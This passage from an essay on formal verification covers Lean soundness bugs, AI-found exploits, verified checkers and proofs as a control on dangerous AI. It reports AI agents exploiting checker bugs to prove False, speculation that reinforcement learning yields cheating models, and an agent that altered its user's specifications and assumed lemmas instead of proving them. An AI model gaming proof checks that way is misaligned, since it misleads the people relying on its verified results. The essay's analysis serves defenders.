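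Checking each proof with two separate checkers protects well against honest mistakes. Suppose each checker misses one faulty proof in a million, and the misses are independent. Both will then miss only one faulty proof in a trillion. But an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can build a single proof that exploits both bugs every time.

The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. That is fair for the Collatz case, but a bug fixed in August was more worrying because Lean's core and nanoda both had it. When the core could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed it was not, instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped a safeguard. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug, but it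 did have the one behind the Collatz disproof, because its handling of such data types was translated from the official core.

The table lists the soundness bugs reported in Lean's notes for versions 4.32.1 to 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) and 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026). It omits changes that the developers described only as hardening or as possible problems. The last column gives the defences that were unaffected, according to the notes or the postmortem.

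| Fixed in | Fault | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | One kind of definition could contain undefined variables | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 | Some arguments of nested data types went unchecked | Current nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | Comparator |
| 4.33.0 | User-chosen names could clash with the core's internal names | Comparator |
| 4.33.0 | The core missed that some types might be propositions | External checkers such as nanoda |
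| 4.33.1 | Results of equality tests depended on the order of earlier tests | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Expressions of unclear status counted as non-propositions | lean4lean (believed) |
| 4.33.1 | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Checkers not built on Lean's runtime |

No single defence covers everything in the table. Comparator blocks tricks that depend on running code alongside the core, while a different checker may catch errors in how the core itself checks proofs.

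The equality bug arose because the core saved time by grouping together expressions that it had found equal. Its equality test never wrongly declares two expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise that they are. For example, it might find that a equals b and b equals c, but fail to confirm directly that a equals c. The core therefore answered "equal" for a and c if it had already run the first two tests, and "not equal" if it had not. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of `False`.

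Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the three bugs fixed in version 4.33.1, and reported them. According to the September release notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a project that only checks its own work. This is essentially Monniaux and Boulmé's argument, now limited to proofs by honest authors.

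Lean's developers also added checks that would catch several kinds of error at once. For example, the core now checks the rules it generates for each data type instead of accepting them unchecked.

### Faults underneath and beside the core

The core is a program, so it depends on a compiler, a runtime and an arithmetic library. The memory fault in the table came from a 32-bit counter that counts the references to an object. Someone with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make the counter wrap round, and the core would then use memory it had already released. Like the overflow that fuzzing lean-zip exposed, this was a bug in Lean's runtime, but it could make Lean accept a false theorem.

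Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases. Official Linux releases of Lean included one of these versions. Since August, Lean has required a newer version of GMP, and its core rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. The mismatch was in a function that extracts part of a string. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition used in proofs returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. By evaluating the same expression both ways, the researchers "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and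 from that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The core was not at fault here. The proof used `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and has the core accept the answer as an axiom. This makes some long calculations practical, but it adds the entire compiler to the trusted computing base. The extra axiom appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms in Lean, and comparator rejects such proofs. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and the mismatch within five days.

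This kind of bug can matter for verified software even if nobody uses `native_decide`, because users run the compiled version of the function, not the version the theorems are about. An honest programmer would rarely ask for a byte at such a position, but an attacker who controls an input file might.

### Checkers with their own proofs

A checker's developers can also prove that it is correct. In an older example, researchers used HOL to verify the theorem prover Milawa and Jitawa, the Lisp runtime it runs on. Kumar co-wrote another verified checker, Candle. His company uses Candle, and he released the Collatz disproof partly to publicise the company. Mario Carneiro and others are verifying lean4lean in Lean, but they have not yet covered nested data types, the feature behind the Collatz bug.

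Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, played a part in confirming the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. In the joint statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain that both checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

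The communities took precautions against both kinds of attack. They ran the checks on exported data, where malicious code in the source files could not affect them, and used two tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed Lean's core, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda and con-leche accepted the full export. A false proof would have had to pass all of these programs, including the verified ones.

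The proofs about con-leche and con-ron assume that set theory is sound. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a logic that can handle arithmetic proves that a program never does something forbidden, but the theorem is false. Then the program breaks the rule on some input after a finite number of steps. The logic can also prove the result of that run, so it contradicts itself.

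A proof of safety can therefore be trusted if the logic is consistent and the checker applies it correctly. Gödel showed that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Verifying a checker removes programming errors like those Lean's developers fixed in 2026, but the consistency of the logic remains an assumption. Few people doubt that assumption, and none of the bugs in the table came from a flaw in Lean's logic.

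### Honest and dishonest authors

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms, bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, such a proof passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and has a flaw that stays hidden for 48 hours or more. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

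Max expects reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat, as it has in other settings, and says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their bugs in deliberate searches or found some while cheating in training. Thomas agrees that AIs will find and exploit more bugs, but thinks proofs that exploit them will be easy to expose. For example, the invalid Collatz definition produces an error at once when written as ordinary source code. A metaprogram that interferes with checking must also use distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, since an AI can produce 100 million lines of code.

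Thomas's argument is strongest when experts already have a reason to be suspicious. A proof that one routine in a cryptographic library meets its specification may attract none of the scrutiny that a disproof of a famous conjecture gets immediately. Honest developers who let AI agents write such proofs may still receive one that exploits a bug. They can reduce the risk by writing the specification themselves and having comparator and an up-to-date independent checker check the proof.

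People who check untrusted Lean proofs need to isolate the machine that processes them. Lean metaprograms can read and write files, so building a malicious project could let an attacker alter the copy of Lean that will check the proof.

The advisory warns that the July bug could undermine evidence used to certify aircraft software and security products, but it names no product whose proof turned out to be false. Kumar's disproof, OpenAI's exploits and the benchmark answers did not concern software that anyone relies on. After a fix, developers can rerun old proofs in the corrected checker. If a proof still passes, the bug did not affect it. If it fails, the code may still be correct but needs a new proof.

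## How far a proof favours the defender

Most of the known flaws in verified systems were outside the proved code. Supporters of verification argue that this record favours defenders, for four reasons:

1. An attacker needs one flaw, and a defender has to remove them all.
2. A proof covers every input, so it removes whole classes of flaw at once.
3. What the proof leaves open is small enough for people to inspect.
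4. The defender therefore gains an advantage that lasts.

Galois, a company that does verification work, relies on the first two points in its post *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. The post warns that defenders will lose a race in which both sides simply look for bugs.

### One flaw or a chain of flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If these chances are independent, the probability that the program has no such flaw is:

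$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Developers who get 99.9% of their functions right will therefore still ship a vulnerable program 63% of the time.

AI has made the remaining flaws easier to find. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, used an AI tool to find Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, Lee reported it on 23 March 2026 and it became public on 29 April. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Copy Fail let anyone with an ordinary account change four bytes in the copy of any file they could read, which an attacker could use to take full control of the machine.

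In October 2026, Anthropic described a second way to gain full control of Linux, which one of its unreleased models had found in laboratory tests. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* places the flaw in the code for multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. Anthropic had reported the flaw, and a fix was available before the announcement.

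Defenders use the same tools. Galois reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Each fix removes a bug that attackers could have used, but nobody knows how many are left.

However, an attacker often needs more than one flaw. Anthropic's model had to combine four bugs in the Chrome browser to get from a web page to running a program outside the browser's sandbox. Fixing any one of them would have broken that chain. If an attacker has to get through four programs in turn, each with a 63% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that all four are vulnerable is 0.63⁴, or about 16%.

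The first claim is most accurate for an operating-system kernel, because the machine's other barriers depend on the kernel. An attacker who had an account could exploit Copy Fail without a second bug. A proof about a kernel therefore helps a defender more than a proof about a program that the kernel already confines.

### What the proofs about 123 libraries guarantee

Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each library has small test programs that pass generated data to its functions.

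Claude turned these tests into specifications and wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the result. For each of 239 test programs p, the theorem has roughly this form:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(|x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}_M(p, x)\ \text{exits normally}\bigr)$$

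Here x is the input and M is a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. To exit normally, the program must finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The theorems cover single-threaded programs with all their library code in one file.

The theorem covers every input up to about 64 million bytes long, and fuzzing cannot come close to that. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second would test about 3 × 10¹³ in a year, but there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible six-byte inputs.

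Work on the proofs exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. In one library, a counter could go below zero and make the program write outside an array while decompressing data. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The theorem's size limit matters here, because a similar bug that needed 65 MB of input would fall outside it. Claude corrected the faults it found and proved the new code.

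The guarantee is much weaker than functional correctness. An image decoder that always produced a black picture would satisfy it, and so would a program that ignored its input and exited. lean-zip's theorem at least requires decompression to recover the original data. The new theorems also don't cover library functions that the test programs never call.

Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, and the RISC-V proofs do not cover the machine code that a compiler produces for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first step for x86, a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, including the parts of the standard C library built into it. Both projects prove properties of the finished machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result.

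Reviewers still have to judge whether the statements are the right ones. The property here is the same for every test program, so they can concentrate on one definition and on the model of the processor and Linux. They also need to look at the test programs, because if a test calls a library only in ways that could never go wrong, its theorem is true but useless.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4's proofs and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. A short, general property such as "does not crash" carries less of this risk than a detailed description of what a program should compute, because it leaves less room for mistakes.

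### The attacker is not bound by the model

A proof covers every input within its model. In Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what security proofs leave out, the authors ask what this means for a real attacker. They distinguish three meanings of "secure":

- The system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over some period.
- It withstands all possible attacks.
- It withstands all attacks by someone with specified powers.

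A proof can rule out only the attacks its model covers, and only if the model matches the real system. People outside the field tend to think it rules out all possible attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the seL4 project explained on its website that the proofs did not guarantee this.

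Rowhammer is a simple example of an attack outside the model. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. Formal models normally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer violates this assumption, but it does not contradict any theorem about the model.

seL4 had a similar gap. In November 2012 its developers finished their proof about information flow. They warned that the proof could miss a piece of processor state that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear when it switches between programs. As an example, they imagined a faulty adaptation of seL4 to a new processor. Within a month, Anna Lyons found exactly this kind of leak on the processor that the proof already covered.

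The leak involved the exclusive monitor, which records whether a program has recently reserved a memory address. One instruction makes a reservation, and another writes to memory only if the reservation still holds. Because the kernel did not clear the monitor between programs, one program could pass a bit to the next by either making a reservation or not. The next program could read the bit by checking whether its own write succeeded, even though the kernel was supposed to keep the two programs apart.

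This case also supports the view that a proof helps the defender. The developers had described the fault before anyone found it, because the proof required them to work out what it did not cover. They then used a detailed model of Arm's instructions to prove that the kernel left no other state of this kind uncleared. The monitor would probably have leaked in an unverified kernel too, but that kernel's developers would have had no written assumption to guide their search.

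Rowhammer also works against unverified software, so a proof does not create that weakness. But a proof can have drawbacks of its own, which Murray and van Oorschot call side effects. seL4's information-flow theorem holds only if the kernel does not deliver device interrupts to programs, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. Someone who only needs programs' memory kept separate, and therefore leaves interrupts on, cannot use the theorem at all, although a weaker version might well be provable.

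Researchers sometimes change a system to make it easier to verify. One team added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and proved the modified version secure. Murray and van Oorschot point out that outsiders could not tell whether the extra message stopped a real attack or just made the proof easier.

They also ask how much a proof is still worth when one of its assumptions fails, but leave the question open. seL4's history suggests that the answer depends on which assumption fails. Meltdown broke only the assumption about information flow, whereas a device that overwrote the kernel's memory would undermine nearly every theorem. Separate theorems with separate lists of assumptions therefore make it easier to limit how much of the proof is lost when an assumption fails.

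### Is the rest small enough to inspect?

The unproved parts can be very small. HACL\*'s hand-written stubs come to 1,800 lines, and the Arm version of seL4 has about 340 lines of assembly. But a few lines can take a lot of work to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. One Arm model they discuss has around 7,000 lines, and a reader has to study its definitions closely to see where it differs from real processors.

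People also do not always inspect what they could. The cache fault in seL4 remained for about 12 years in code that the developers had listed as unproved, and the two errors in libcrux's ML-KEM specification lasted 18 months. According to Murray and van Oorschot, few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to check a proof's assumptions.

AI can take over some of this work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 old bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code, either alone or with the rule that the code broke:

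| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

A written rule made the bugs much easier to find, which suggests that a specification is useful even for code that nobody has proved correct. The experiment probably overstates the effect, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug violated, whereas a real specification has many rules, most of which the code follows.

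Attackers can read published specifications too. They can use seL4's list of assumptions to choose which parts of the system to study. Defenders can examine the same parts first, but only if they do so before releasing the software.

Anthropic's researchers also found new flaws in software that other guarantees depend on. One was in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware, and could have let unverified firmware run. Others were in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. As AI gets better at finding such flaws, leaving the trusted computing base unexamined will become more dangerous.

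Human review can also fail when an AI writes the proofs. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes writing the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, and leaving nearly all the code and all the proofs to an AI agent. The solver's main invariant took about 50 lines, and Spiwack at first left parts of it out. The agent sometimes altered his specifications or assumed a lemma instead of proving it. He recommends keeping the statements that matter in a separate place, so that reviewers can easily spot changes and don't have to search for the statements among thousands of lines of proof.

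### Cost and scale

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper, because the checker would reject the AI's bad attempts. He also considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. That was too optimistic about Lean in 2026, but he was right about the cost. CryptoProver, for example, verified a cryptographic library in half a day for less than $500, while Inc. Russia reports that a similar job had taken three specialists five months.

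Proofs can still be expensive despite these savings. Spiwack estimated that the proofs for his solver cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. The AI wrote the program and its proofs much faster than a person could have, but he thought he could have written just the program by hand in less time.

Large programs are a harder problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses evidence from seL4 to suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the program's length. If a program of L lines took P person-years to verify, and AI makes the work s times as fast, then n lines would take:

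$$E = \frac{P}{s}\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2$$

The table applies this formula with the essay's figures for seL4 (10,000 lines and 20 person-years). The last column shows what would be possible with 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into writing the Linux kernel.

| AI speed-up | Effort for 100,000 lines (person-years) | Effort for Linux, 40 million lines (person-years) | Largest program for 7,500 person-years (lines) |
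|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 320 million | 190,000 |
| 10 times | 200 | 32 million | 610,000 |
| 100 times | 20 | 3.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 320,000 | 6.1 million |

The essay predicted that AI would make the work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. CryptoProver's result suggests that this estimate was far too low for small, well-specified code. But if the formula is right, even a thousandfold speed-up would not make verifying Linux feasible.

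The formula may not hold for other software. It comes from one kernel, whose parts depend heavily on each other and whose developers proved functional correctness. The 123 libraries are separate, and the property proved about them is simpler. Under the formula, a single program of a million lines would take 200,000 person-years to verify without AI, while 100 separate programs of 10,000 lines each would take 2,000 in total.

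Splitting a system into isolated parts could save a great deal of proof work if the connections between them are easy to specify. Linux does not isolate most of its drivers, so a fault in almost any of them can damage the rest of the kernel. A small verified kernel that isolates its drivers avoids this, but existing software has to be adapted to run on it.

Users also have to adopt the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for protecting web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people use it. Applications written for OpenSSL, its popular unverified rival, would need rewriting to work with it.

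### How long the advantage lasts

A proof rules out every bug of a certain kind in the code it covers, whereas a patch usually removes only one. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, no attacker will find a bug of that kind there, however skilled they are or however much computing power they have. This is the strongest argument for verification now that AI can search for flaws so cheaply.

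However, the advantage lasts only while the code and its surroundings stay the same. A new feature can break old proofs, although Spiwack found that AI agents were good at repairing them. A new processor may not match the old model, and a newly discovered attack may use something that every earlier model left out.

Defenders therefore still need tests. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the code. His company has an interest in saying so, but his account fits the experience with CompCert and seL4, where testing found faults outside the proofs.

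### Proofs as a defence against dangerous AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false or do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful software should carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that computer chips should not run software without one. Other machines would check proofs too. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not start until it received a proof that the requested sequence was safe.

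Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as evidence that people can build verified systems with enormous effort, and expect AI to do the same work quickly. They want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. For most of these systems, they expect AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. He thinks developers who used only verified software could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

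The record of verified software suggests that computer security is harder to specify than Tegmark and Omohundro expect. They postpone the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier goals, such as ensuring that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. But an attacker who steals a password through a side channel has valid credentials. They also mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was "00000000" for 15 years, and a lock proved to open only for the correct code would still have opened for anyone who guessed it.

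Some properties of AI systems are precise enough to prove today. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to check that a company is offering the model the evaluator tested. The developers used Lean to prove properties of the method, but they do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand. The method also needs about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use of the model, and it does not show whether a reply is harmless.

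"Causes no harm" is much harder to specify. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. They allow for uncertainty, so the proof might show only that the chance of harm is below some limit ε. That limit holds only if the model is right. If δ is the chance that the model is wrong about the action in question, then:

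$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose a proof limits the risk within the model to one in a million, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. The limit on the real risk is then just over 1%, and a proof that lowered the risk within the model to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Engineers can reduce the chance that a model of a processor is wrong by comparing it with real chips, but nobody has a good enough model of a new virus's effects on human beings to start from.

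Critics of the programme use biology to show how far away such a model is. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, using a model of about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to have its full effect. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more general doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Something similar happened on a small scale when Spectre showed that processor models had left out a way for secrets to leak.

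Supporters reply that AI will also make people better at building models, and that the alternative is to face very capable attackers with no guarantees. They also argue that tests are a poor defence against an AI that looks for whatever the tests missed. But an AI can also search for mistakes in a model, so a model that is wrong about 1% of ordinary requests may be wrong about nearly all the requests that a hostile AI chooses.

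Engineers could avoid some of the biology by proving a stricter rule, that a DNA machine makes only sequences from an approved list. The proof would need a model of the machine and its software, but not of the human body. The rule would also stop a dangerous virus that nobody had seen before, provided it was not on the list. But scientists could not make a harmless new sequence until somebody approved it. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences were safe, including which ones someone could combine into something dangerous.
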